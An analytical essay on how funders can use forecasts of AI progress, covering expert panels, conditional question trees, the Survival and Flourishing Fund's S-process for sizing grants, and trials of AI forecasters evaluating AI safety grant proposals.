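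A question from the eighth survey shows how quickly this can happen. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5, a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the record kept doubling every seven months from there, it would pass 6.5 hours by the end of the year.

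The same experts gave an even chance that the record would reach eight hours by 2030. At the pace implied by their forecast for 2026, the record would reach eight hours around September 2027. The two medians may come from different people, so they don't have to agree, but the gap is large. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or they had not compared their answers. A funder can run this check on any panel that gives both a near-term and a later forecast, years before either comes due.

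Allocators would benefit more from knowing which panelists to listen to. The institute's chief executive has called the typical accuracy of both experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities underwhelming, and has said that the institute is using the panel to identify the best AI forecasters and hopes to share results soon. So far, allocators have only the group medians.

### Whom to believe when the groups disagree

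The four AI results from the tournament are some evidence for trusting experts over superforecasters on AI progress. If we multiply the probabilities each group gave to what happened, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, an allocator who had trusted the groups equally should now trust the experts about 65 times as much.

The four questions are far from independent, because the same advances in language models probably affected all of them. If they count as one surprise, the fair ratio is closer to the average for a single question, a little under 3 to 1. The true ratio should be somewhere between that and 65 to 1, and the climate results are a reason to stay near the lower end. For some forecasts, the choice makes little difference. On the question about AGI by 2030, equal trust gives 5%, a ratio of 3 to 1 gives 7%, and a ratio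 of 65 to 1 gives just under 9%.

It matters much more when one of the groups consists of AI safety researchers who expect transformative AI within a few years. Take the funder from the first section, who should choose programme A if fast progress has more than a 40% chance and programme B otherwise. Suppose a broad panel gives fast progress 15% and a group of safety researchers gives it 65%. If w is the funder's trust in the safety researchers, as a share of the total, then

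probability of fast progress = 0.15(1 − w) + 0.65w = 0.15 + 0.5w

This passes 40% when w is more than one half. The funder only has to decide whether the safety researchers deserve more than half of its trust, not who is right about AI. If that trust starts at 30%, one surprise that favours them by a little under 3 to 1 would raise it to about 55%, and the funder should switch. If it starts at 10%, the same surprise would raise it to only about 24%, and the funder should stay with B.

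Averaging like this is appropriate when the funder must pick one programme. If the funder can split its budget, the disagreement is also a reason to fund some work that would be useful only if the less trusted group is right.

A group's name is a poor guide to how much trust it deserves. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters that expects much more from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one reader guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology, but warned that the two sets of questions were hard to compare. An allocator who wants the opinion of "superforecasters" can therefore get quite different answers from different groups.

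Who sits on the panel matters for the same reason. The institute's chief executive was surprised that so few of the experts the institute recruited expect the kind of transformation that leaders of AI companies describe, and wants future studies to include more people who do. Until then, the panel's median can't show how accurate that view is, because it mostly reflects the beliefs of people who don't hold it.

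### Questions that bear on no decision

A panel could be accurate and representative and still answer the wrong questions. Sempere contrasts most AI forecasting with how someone might decide whether to found a company, where they would use each number directly in the decision. That person could look up how often start-ups succeed, how their friends' companies have done, and what steps lie between the idea and a profit, then compare the likely income with a salary.

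The institute's own tournament contains the kind of question that Sempere criticises on Metaculus. One of its key questions for 2030 is what percentage of American GDP will come from software and information services. Sempere finds it curious that AI forecasting has drifted away from decisions, because the modern study of forecasting began as an attempt to improve the usefulness of American intelligence reports, which served particular decisions.

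This is partly because questions tied to a decision are usually harder to write. Sempere's group once wanted to ask about "leading" AI labs. A list of names would leave out newcomers, so the group counted any lab that in the past two years had trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run at the time. Someone then has to keep records of the largest runs. Even the price of computing power, which a company planning a data centre would want to know, is ambiguous when a chip maker invests a billion dollars in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products.

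Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions about a vague idea and combining the answers into an index. He also finds it more useful for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report that contains predictions. Both approaches cost more than a list of separate questions.

Broad questions have the advantage of being useful to many organisations. A foundation, a ministry and an electricity company can all use a forecast of when AI will do most office work, whereas a question about one foundation's research programme helps only that foundation. The panel's choice of topics therefore makes more sense as a public service than as advice to its funder. But readers still have to work out for themselves what follows from each answer.

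### Conditional trees

The institute has tried to choose questions more systematically with what it calls conditional trees. An interviewer asks an expert about an important later outcome, such as a catastrophe by 2100, and then asks which earlier events would most change the expert's view of it. Each event becomes a forecasting question, which branches into further questions that may differ depending on whether the event happened.

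To rank the questions, one has to measure how far each answer is likely to move the expert. Let p be the probability of the early event, a the probability of the later outcome if the event happens, and b its probability if the event doesn't. The expert's present probability for the outcome is pa + (1 − p)b. A simple measure of how informative the question is, in percentage points, is then

expected shift = 2p(1 − p) × |a − b|

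The score is high only if the two answers lead to very different beliefs and neither answer is almost certain in advance. Forecasters who prefer Brier scores can use p(1 − p)(a − b)², the expected improvement in the expert's score on the later outcome from learning the answer.

For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, and how likely this would be if evaluations showed AI systems outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Given that result, the superforecasters' median was 18%. Suppose a superforecaster agrees with that median, gives the result a 25% chance, and would put the acceleration at 6% without it. The superforecaster's present probability of the acceleration is 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 6%, or 9%. Learning whether the evaluations showed that result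 would shift this probability by an expected 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 12, or 4.5 percentage points.

Participants in METR's study thought they would learn little if AI outscored humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. When a result is this expected, p in the formula is close to 1. If the result has a 90% chance, and the probability of the acceleration is 9.5% with it and 4.5% without it, the expected shift is only 0.9 percentage points. A question about the longer projects is five times as informative, even though AI may be more likely to pass the shorter test.

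The next level of the tree works the same way. If AI beats researchers on the month-long projects, it may be well worth asking whether companies then let it run most of their research, but if it doesn't, that question might hardly matter. A tree lets forecasters spend their time on the branch where the question is informative, instead of answering it in both cases as they would with a list.

These scores rest on what experts say they would believe after an event, and people may not change their minds as they predicted. No one can ever score their answers about an outcome that didn't happen. A panel that surveys the same people every month could at least test their answers about the outcome that did, by asking beforehand what would change their views and then checking whether it did.

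### When the sceptics can hardly move

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find the questions that would change their beliefs most. The questions had to have answers by 2030. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

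Probability theory limits what such a search can find. If a person gives an event probability p, learning that it has happened can multiply their probability for the later outcome by at most 1/p. If sceptics think an event has a 10% chance, seeing it happen can raise their probability from 0.12% to at most 1.2%. They could reach the concerned group's 20% only by seeing something they had given less than about a 1 in 170 chance. The concerned group is much easier to move in principle, because learning whether an event with an even chance has happened could take its members down to almost zero or up to 40%.

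Someone who averages expected shifts over both groups will therefore choose questions that move the concerned people and learn very little about what would persuade the sceptics. For sceptics, relative changes may be more useful to look for, such as a tenfold rise from 0.12%. A funder that already treats AI risk as a priority might gain more from questions that divide the experts it trusts, since their disagreements are more likely to affect which grants it makes.

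An allocator needs questions whose answers could change a decision, not just an expert's belief. The informative question about month-long projects would move the superforecaster's estimate from 9% to 18% if the answer were yes, or to 6% if it were no. A funder who switches programmes at 40% would choose B either way, so the answer doesn't help. A funder with a threshold of 15% would switch on a yes. To build a useful tree, an allocator should start with a choice, such as whether programme A will do more good than programme B, and ask which early events would reverse it. The tree needs only ordinary conditional forecasts, because the funder observes the early events and doesn't cause them. Comparing the programmes still requires causal forecasts.

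AI forecasters could supply the many conditional forecasts that a full tree needs. However, about a year before speaking to Astral Codex Ten in 2026, the institute's researchers found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### The request for proposals on benchmarks

The institute says its confidential work has influenced AI companies and governments. Its clearest public claim about a funder is that the tournament partly inspired Open Philanthropy to request proposals for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The forecasters had predicted that AI systems would score close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They had also made clear that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle their disagreements about AI's effect on the world, so a funder that wanted to learn from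 benchmarks would need new ones.

AI systems outgrew the old benchmarks sooner than the forecasters expected. The error did no harm here, because faster progress strengthened the case for replacing those benchmarks. METR's study supports the same decision, since its participants expected to learn much more from month-long research projects than from day-long tasks that AI would soon master.

There is less evidence that the tournament changed the decision. The institute says that Open Philanthropy's published request cites the tournament, and that the institute was told the forecasts had played a part in the idea and the launch. The citation shows that Open Philanthropy used the forecasts, but not that it would have made no request without them, and the institute claims only part of the credit. Open Philanthropy had other reasons to doubt the old benchmarks. The forecasts it bought from Hypermind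 had already greatly underestimated progress on MATH, and it employed people who followed AI closely enough to see the scores rising. Since Open Philanthropy has funded both the tournament and the panel, neither organisation is a disinterested judge of how useful the forecasts were.

The tournament may still have made the request earlier or more ambitious, and either change would have been valuable while models were improving so fast.

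## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: turning expert judgements into grant sizes

An expert panel can estimate how likely fast AI progress is, but a funder still has to decide how much money each applicant should get. Jaan Tallinn, one of the founding engineers of Skype, makes that decision with the help of outside evaluators and software. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Through the fund, Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

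### How the software divides the money

For each applicant, each evaluator draws a marginal value function, a curve showing the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. The curve slopes down because an organisation usually pays for its best ideas first. In the 2021 round, evaluators set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the curve bends between those two points. They read each other's notes, argued about their disagreements in meetings, and redrew their curves until a deadline. The software then allocated the budget in $1,000 steps, each to the applicant whose next dollar was worth most.

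Suppose one evaluator has $1 million for two applicants. The first dollar to X is worth 10, and the value falls in a straight line to 0 at $1 million. The first dollar to Y is worth 6, falling to 0 at $1.5 million. The first $400,000 all goes to X, at which point X's next dollar is also worth only 6. After that the software keeps the two values equal. Y's line is flatter, so Y gets five dollars for every two that go to X. With x and y in millions of dollars, the money runs out when

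10 − 10x = 6 − 4y and x + y = 1

X gets about $571,000 and Y about $429,000. By the evaluator's own numbers, giving everything to X would have done about 20% less good.

The units are arbitrary. If an evaluator multiplied all their numbers by ten, the grants would stay the same, so two evaluators don't have to agree on what a 10 means.

The funder also draws curves showing the value of letting each evaluator direct another dollar. The software assigns each $1,000 to an evaluator, then to that evaluator's best remaining applicant. Before committing any money, the funder can try different weights and see which grants would result. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts himself.

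### When the evaluators disagree

Suppose the funder adds a second evaluator, who agrees about Y but thinks X is worthless, and lets each evaluator direct $500,000. The second evaluator gives everything to Y. That makes Y's next dollar less valuable to the first evaluator, who then gives everything to X. Both applicants get $500,000, so X gets only $71,000 less than it did with one evaluator, even though the second would give it nothing.

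If the funder trusts the first evaluator more, X gets that evaluator's entire budget, up to $571,000. If the budget is larger than that, the final split is exactly the one the first evaluator would have chosen alone, because they can give less to Y to offset what the second evaluator gives.

Other ways of combining the same two opinions have very different results:

| Method | Grant to X | Grant to Y |
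|---|---|---|
| First evaluator alone | $571,000 | $429,000 |
| S-process with equal budgets | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| One curve averaged from both evaluators | $333,000 | $667,000 |
| Committee that funds only what both support | $0 | $1,000,000 |

According to the *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its method to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that excite everyone. This makes sense if that evaluator knows something the others don't, perhaps from understanding an unusual research field. A committee would tend to reject such a project.

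But an enthusiast may also be wrong. If twelve evaluators judge a project with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average. Averaging the estimates cancels much of this error, as it did for the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. The S-process also treats an evaluator who thinks X is useless the same as one who thinks it is dangerous, since both spend their money elsewhere. An evaluator who fears harm has to persuade X's advocate or the funder not to fund it.

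The fund now hedges between the two approaches. Its software includes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's. Averaging makes the evaluators' units matter. If the second evaluator in the example multiplied all their numbers by ten, a plain average would give X nothing, so the fund weights the curves to give each evaluator equal influence. The fund used the imaginary evaluator's curves to allocate about a tenth of the money in 2025.

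### The 2025 round

The 2025 round appears to be the latest with published results. Its twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants, well above the planned $10–20 million and the roughly $19 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was pledged to match gifts from other donors, so recipients get that part only if they raise outside money. The software favoured applicants who accepted such pledges because it also counted the effect of the outside money.

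*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis, sorted 89 recipients into one or two causes each after a brief look at their websites, and estimated that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The AI share is approximate, and Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* gives a range of $28.1–30.6 million, or 82 to 89% of the total. The largest grant on the fund's list, $2.04 million, went to the AI Futures Project, and Metaculus got $750,000, so the fund pays for forecasts, though it doesn't require its own evaluators to make them.

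The weights that the funder gave the evaluators probably mattered a great deal. Six evaluators formed a main group, three focused on fairness and three on freedom, although all of them could support any applicant. The fund had expected the fairness and freedom groups to direct $2–4 million each. The fairness group directed $1.8 million and the freedom group $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main group, which had twice as many members. The curves alone would not show this. The fund publishes how much each group gave each applicant, but not individual evaluators' curves or weights.

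About a third of the listed recipients got money from only one of the four sources, including the imaginary evaluator. PIBBSS, a research organisation, got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the freedom group and nothing from the imaginary evaluator. FAR AI, which does AI safety research, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the imaginary evaluator. The fund's enthusiasts clearly supported different projects from those its evaluators favoured on average. But a grant of nothing from the imaginary evaluator doesn't prove that the average opinion of a project was low, because if a group had already funded the project, there would have been little left for the imaginary evaluator to add.

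### Complaints from the evaluators

Most of the public criticism comes from people who have evaluated applications for SFF. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator in the 2026 round, calls the process slow and unpleasant for applicants and evaluators. Its author still considers the grants "moderately good", and guesses that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

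The most obvious problem is lack of time. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that evaluators in 2026 faced over 200 applications and were expected to commit 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application before subtracting any time for meetings. Mowshowitz, the blogger Zvi from the first section, has served in four rounds and often spent much longer than the fund asked, but still felt "starved for time". He considers the specific criticisms in the other evaluator's post valid, though his overall opinion of the process remains positive. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, which he wrote after the two previous rounds, says that evaluators inevitably relied heavily on rules of thumb.

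Nine minutes is not long to draw a curve, and the grants are sensitive to its shape. Suppose X's staff convince the evaluator in the first example that they could use $2 million instead of $1 million. The first dollar is still worth 10, but the value of each further dollar now falls half as fast, and X's grant rises from $571,000 to $889,000. So applicants have a reason to present ambitious plans for money they may not need. The grants also depend on how much more valuable evaluators rate one project than another. In 2021 evaluators mostly used the numbers to rank projects, although the best projects may be many times as valuable as the good ones. If X's first dollar is worth 100 instead of 10, and X can still use only $1 million, X should get about $942,000.

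Evaluators can also gain by hiding what they like. Suppose both draw the original curve for X. The first also likes Y, and the second likes another applicant, Z, just as much as the first likes Y. If both are honest, X gets $500,000 and Y and Z get $250,000 each. If the second evaluator pretends that X is worthless, Z gets $500,000, and the first evaluator pays all of the $429,000 that X receives, which leaves $71,000 for Y. Mowshowitz says that such tricks are possible but obvious to the other participants, and that the fund shuts out people who try them. This defence depends on evaluators knowing each other well enough to notice the tricks.

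That familiarity brings conflicts of interest. Two members of the main group in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which applied in the same round. The 2021 rules barred evaluators from funding organisations with which they had a conflict, but let their colleagues fund them. In 2025 the institute received $1.61 million, all but $46,000 of it from the freedom group. This is what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares stood aside and someone else was enthusiastic. But standing aside can't remove the advantage of being known to the people who decide. Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop the software, received $1.31 million in the same round.

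### What the fund has changed

A full round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and forecasts of AI progress can move by years within a few months. To get money out faster, the fund lets people it trusts approve smaller "speculation grants" in advance, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval. In 2025 these grants had already paid out $6.15 million of what the evaluators later recommended. They had also paid certain recipients a total of $0.59 million more than the evaluators thought they should get. If the evaluators were right, that excess was a modest cost of funding recipients sooner.

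Since Mowshowitz's first round in 2021, the fund has also added a preliminary evaluation of applications. In 2026 the evaluators had better tools, including AI tools, and Mowshowitz thought they helped a lot, but over 200 applications remained after the filtering. For 2026 the fund planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, with evaluators who know those subjects. The company that runs the fund has replied publicly to the post that called it suboptimal.

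Lightcone Infrastructure has built its own version for several funders at once. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, which removes much of the burden that Mowshowitz describes. They earn 2% of the money that funders let them direct. This pays for more careful work, but it rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust whether or not the grants turn out well. However, funders can use the platform's records of the evaluators' debates to judge whom to trust next time.

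### Judgements that nobody scores

When an evaluator says that X's first dollar is worth 10, that number depends on forecasts of what X will achieve, whether another donor would step in, and how much time remains before advanced AI arrives. If X trains researchers and the evaluator halves the chance that they will finish in time to matter, X's whole curve falls by half and its grant drops from $571,000 to $333,000. AI timelines can therefore change the size of a grant through the S-process. But the number is not itself a forecast, because no later event can show that it should have been 7. The curve also doesn't show which belief changed, so nobody can check that belief later.

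Unlike the predictions that Open Philanthropy scored, a marginal value is supposed to measure the difference that more money makes. Estimating that difference is more useful, but the fund doesn't check whether the estimates are accurate.

The S-process also makes it easy to check whether an evaluator's judgement changed a decision. The fund can rerun the software without that evaluator and list every grant that changes. None of the funders in the earlier sections could measure an adviser's influence so directly. But this doesn't show whether the changed grants were better, and no one appears to have published an evaluation of the fund's past grants. Private reviews may exist, since the fund's terms allow it to share applications with funders who want to evaluate past work.

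The fund could learn a lot by comparing past grants that depended on a single enthusiastic evaluator with those that the imaginary average evaluator would have made anyway. If independent reviewers found that the first group had achieved less per dollar, the fund would have a reason to let the average evaluator allocate more than a tenth of the money.

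## AI forecasters applied to grant proposals

An AI forecaster can research a grant proposal for about $3 and, unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, produces probabilities that somebody can eventually check against outcomes. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, describes an August 2026 trial in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. It ran its tool on 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels each, for $57 in total.

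### One question for eighteen proposals

FutureSearch searched fundraising sites in late July for AI safety projects that still needed money. The final list covers advocacy, technical research, training, journalism and policy, and the requests range from $50,000 to $2.9 million.

To compare such different projects, FutureSearch needed an outcome they could all achieve, and it chose uptake by outsiders because impact is hard to measure. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on work the project had produced after 1 August 2026. It then wrote a specific milestone for each proposal. The milestone for Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, was that two leading AI companies or government safety institutes would document using its tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch left out projects that didn't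 suit the question, such as community spaces and public awareness efforts.

For each proposal, the tool made a causal forecast, giving one probability if the donor contributed nothing, one if the donor contributed part of the amount and one if the donor contributed all of it. The $0 forecast accounts for the possibility that the project might find the money elsewhere. The tool ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal.

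ControlAI, a campaign group, sought $1 million. Its milestone was to have 250 sitting members of the European Parliament and the legislatures of G7 countries other than the United States listed on its public campaign statements. The tool estimated a 39% chance of this if the donor contributed nothing, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with the full $1 million.

ControlAI claims more than 155 supporters in the British and Canadian parliaments. The tool estimated 120 to 130, counting only sitting members whom ControlAI lists individually. Reaching 250 would take about four new signatures a month for 29 months. According to the tool's rationale, $250,000 would pay for modest expansion in Canada and Germany and add 25 to 45 signatures. The full amount would roughly double ControlAI's capacity outside the United States and encourage other funders to give. Politics and a shortage of local staff could still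 keep the total below 250.

The GPAI Policy Lab asked for $2.47 million to develop "proof of training", a cryptographic way to verify how a developer trained a model. Its milestone was for one AI company, government institute or standards body to use, test or formally cite the results. The tool estimated an 11% chance of reaching this milestone with no money from the donor, 16% with $250,000 and 27% with the full amount.

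Nobody has shown that the necessary proofs work at the scale of a large model, and even if they do, they may need too much computation to be practical. Funding would help mainly by speeding up the work. With the full amount, the lab would probably have usable prototypes between late 2027 and mid-2028, leaving outsiders a few months to adopt one before the deadline. Adoption in early 2029 would count as a failure, although it might be just as valuable.

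### Why the largest gain may not be the best grant

FutureSearch sorted the proposals by how much full funding would raise the probability, and warned readers that this was not a ranking of their worth. Dividing each gain by the sum requested changes the order considerably:

| Proposal | Sum requested | Chance with $0 | Chance with full sum | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
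| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Evitable | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Token taxes | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |

ControlAI has the largest gain of the 18 proposals but ranks sixth per dollar. AI Safety Camp ranks first per dollar by a wide margin because it requested so little money.

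The partial contributions give a rough version of the curves that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators draw. ControlAI's first $250,000 buys 15 points, or 6 per $100,000, and the remaining $750,000 buys 16 points, or about 2 per $100,000. A donor with $1 million who valued all the milestones equally should split the money. Giving ControlAI $250,000 and fully funding AI Safety Camp, the token tax proposal and a $200,000 research project on world models would cost $870,000 and buy 59 points, nearly twice the 31 points from giving everything to ControlAI.

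ControlAI's gain per dollar is nearly five times that of the GPAI Policy Lab, but the milestones aren't equally valuable. A donor should prefer the lab only if one outside adoption of its method would be worth at least about five times as much as ControlAI's 250 signatures. The tool can't determine that, and two well-informed donors could easily disagree about it.

The size of a gain also depends on the threshold FutureSearch chose. Suppose the final number of ControlAI's signatures follows a normal distribution. If $250,000 adds 35 signatures and raises the chance of reaching 250 from 39% to 54%, the standard deviation must be about 92. If $1 million raises the chance to 70%, it must add about 74 signatures. Those 74 signatures raise the probability by 31 points here, but would have raised it by only about 16 points if the threshold were 150 signatures, or about 11 if it were 400. ControlAI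 tops the list partly because its milestone was neither very easy nor very hard. A donor would learn more from a forecast of the number of signatures at each funding level, since 240 signatures are worth nearly as much as 250.

### Checking the tool's answers

FutureSearch tested its own product and has published no independent assessment of these forecasts, which it says won't resolve until the end of 2028. Even then, only the probability for the amount the donor actually gave can be scored.

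A lottery among proposals could show the average gain from funding, but it would need to include many proposals. Across the 18 proposals here, the average probability was 33% without the donor's money and 47% with full funding. The funder would need roughly 350 independent proposals to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The 18 outcomes are not independent, since a serious AI accident could make politicians more receptive to several of the advocacy groups at once.

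FutureSearch did compare its tool with Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent made by Anthropic, on three proposals. It gave the agent the same background and told it to estimate the effect of the donor's decision, because agents otherwise tend to give an ordinary conditional forecast. These were the two systems' answers for a contribution of $0:

| Proposal | FutureSearch's tool | Claude Code |
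|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |
| Transluce | 21% | 25% |

The specialised tool probably researched ControlAI better than the agent did. The agent accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters and called an evaluation of the campaign independent, although a notice at the top of the evaluation disclosed that its authors overlapped with ControlAI's staff. On the GPAI Policy Lab, the agent found useful evidence that the tool missed. The lab's chief executive sits on the scientific panel that advises the European Union on its AI law, and enforcement of the law's rules on general-purpose AI, which began in August 2026, could create demand for the lab's work.

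The two systems' forecasts for the lab differ by 17 points, which is more than the gain the tool predicts from $2.47 million. That difference wouldn't matter if each system's error were the same at every funding level, because the error would cancel when the $0 forecast was subtracted from the funded one. FutureSearch reports only the agent's forecasts for $0, so readers can't tell whether the two systems' estimates of the gain also differ.

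The tool didn't contact any of the applicants. FutureSearch also warns that the tool spends little effort on red flags that hardly affect the milestone, so a project with a good chance of two citations could still have an untrustworthy treasurer. The company therefore recommends further checks before anyone gives money. Still, the forecasts don't have to be very good to be worth buying, since improving $1 million of grants by less than a hundredth of one percent would cover the $57 price. This assumes the donor doesn't trust the forecasts so much that they lead to worse grants. FutureSearch names no donor who has used the forecasts to make a grant.

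### How accurate AI forecasters are on ordinary questions

FutureSearch bases its confidence on results from thousands of other questions, on which it says its tool beat all leading off-the-shelf agents. Outside evidence on AI forecasters in general comes mainly from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and from Metaculus tournaments.

Software generates half of ForecastBench's questions from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction platforms. In an earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, but by July 2026 it thought this had probably already happened. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity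 with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time, so the result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better by discussing questions in teams and revising their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the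 comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

A bigger problem for grantmakers is that ForecastBench's participants see a price or crowd forecast with each platform question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much their own forecasts improved on it. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of specialised systems, scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't.

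An AI forecaster that evaluates grants has no market price to use. For example, no market exists on whether two safety institutes will adopt Transluce's tools. The forecaster's ForecastBench score on platform questions therefore probably overstates how well it will do on grant proposals. A specialised system should do much better than the baseline models' 51.5 because it can search for evidence, but the benchmark doesn't show how much better.

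Metaculus's tournaments are a better guide, because the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots on 99 questions. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in spring.

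Donors may get more accurate forecasts by combining a few good bots than by relying on one. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. These differences could be due to chance, but combining a few good bots costs little. Adding many weak bots makes the forecast worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to people and bots, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The fifth-placed AI, FutureSearch, had finished 41st in the spring bot tournament because it answered only 51 of the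 297 questions, though its average score would have put it in the top five. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and winning any large contest usually takes luck as well as skill.

These results make it hard to justify a donor paying more than $10,000 for a human superforecast of an ordinary question about the next few months. They are weaker evidence about a causal question with a deadline 29 months away. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found AI forecasters much weaker on conditional questions. They told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement, but that AI forecasters were probably still worse than top superforecasters on these questions. The institute was preparing a better test.

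### Keeping the answers hidden

Developers often test a forecaster on events that have already happened, because they can get thousands of scores in a day. But the model may have learned the answer in training or may find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two old ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. At that rate, if a system reads 39 results per question and leaks occur independently, almost half of its questions will have at least one leak. Leaks could easily explain an advantage of 0.003. The developers also ran a live test, but it covered only 64 markets, too few to tell whether the system was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

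ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. FutureSearch's 18 forecasts are also about future events, so in late 2028 they will be a fair test of the tool's ordinary accuracy. FutureSearch doesn't say how many of the thousands of questions in its earlier evaluations were about the past.

A different weakness of published grant forecasts is that applicants can read them. Applicants whose milestone requires two citations from government bodies could pursue those citations even if other work would do more good. Applicants can also write web pages that impress the AI researching their proposal. Claude Code accepted ControlAI's supporter count, which shows that such pages could have this effect even if nobody intends to deceive.

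### People forecasting with an AI assistant

Most allocators would probably use an AI forecast as advice and make up their own minds. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how well people forecast with such help. They gave six questions to 991 participants recruited online, with a bonus for accuracy. One group could consult an advanced language model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same kind of model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, the historical frequencies of similar events. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

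Both advanced assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped almost as much as the good one. One of the six questions strongly influenced this result. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers found that outlier after seeing the data, so the larger difference is only suggestive. The experiment had nearly a thousand people but only six events, a small sample of the questions a funder might ask. It also had no group working entirely without AI, and it can't separate the effect of the better model from the effect of being offered a number.

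AI models have improved a great deal since then, which raises the question of whether people still add anything. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot in which 78 students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Twelve teams had no AI and fourteen could use a language model, but each person entered their own forecast. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

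| Forecasters | Number of people | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
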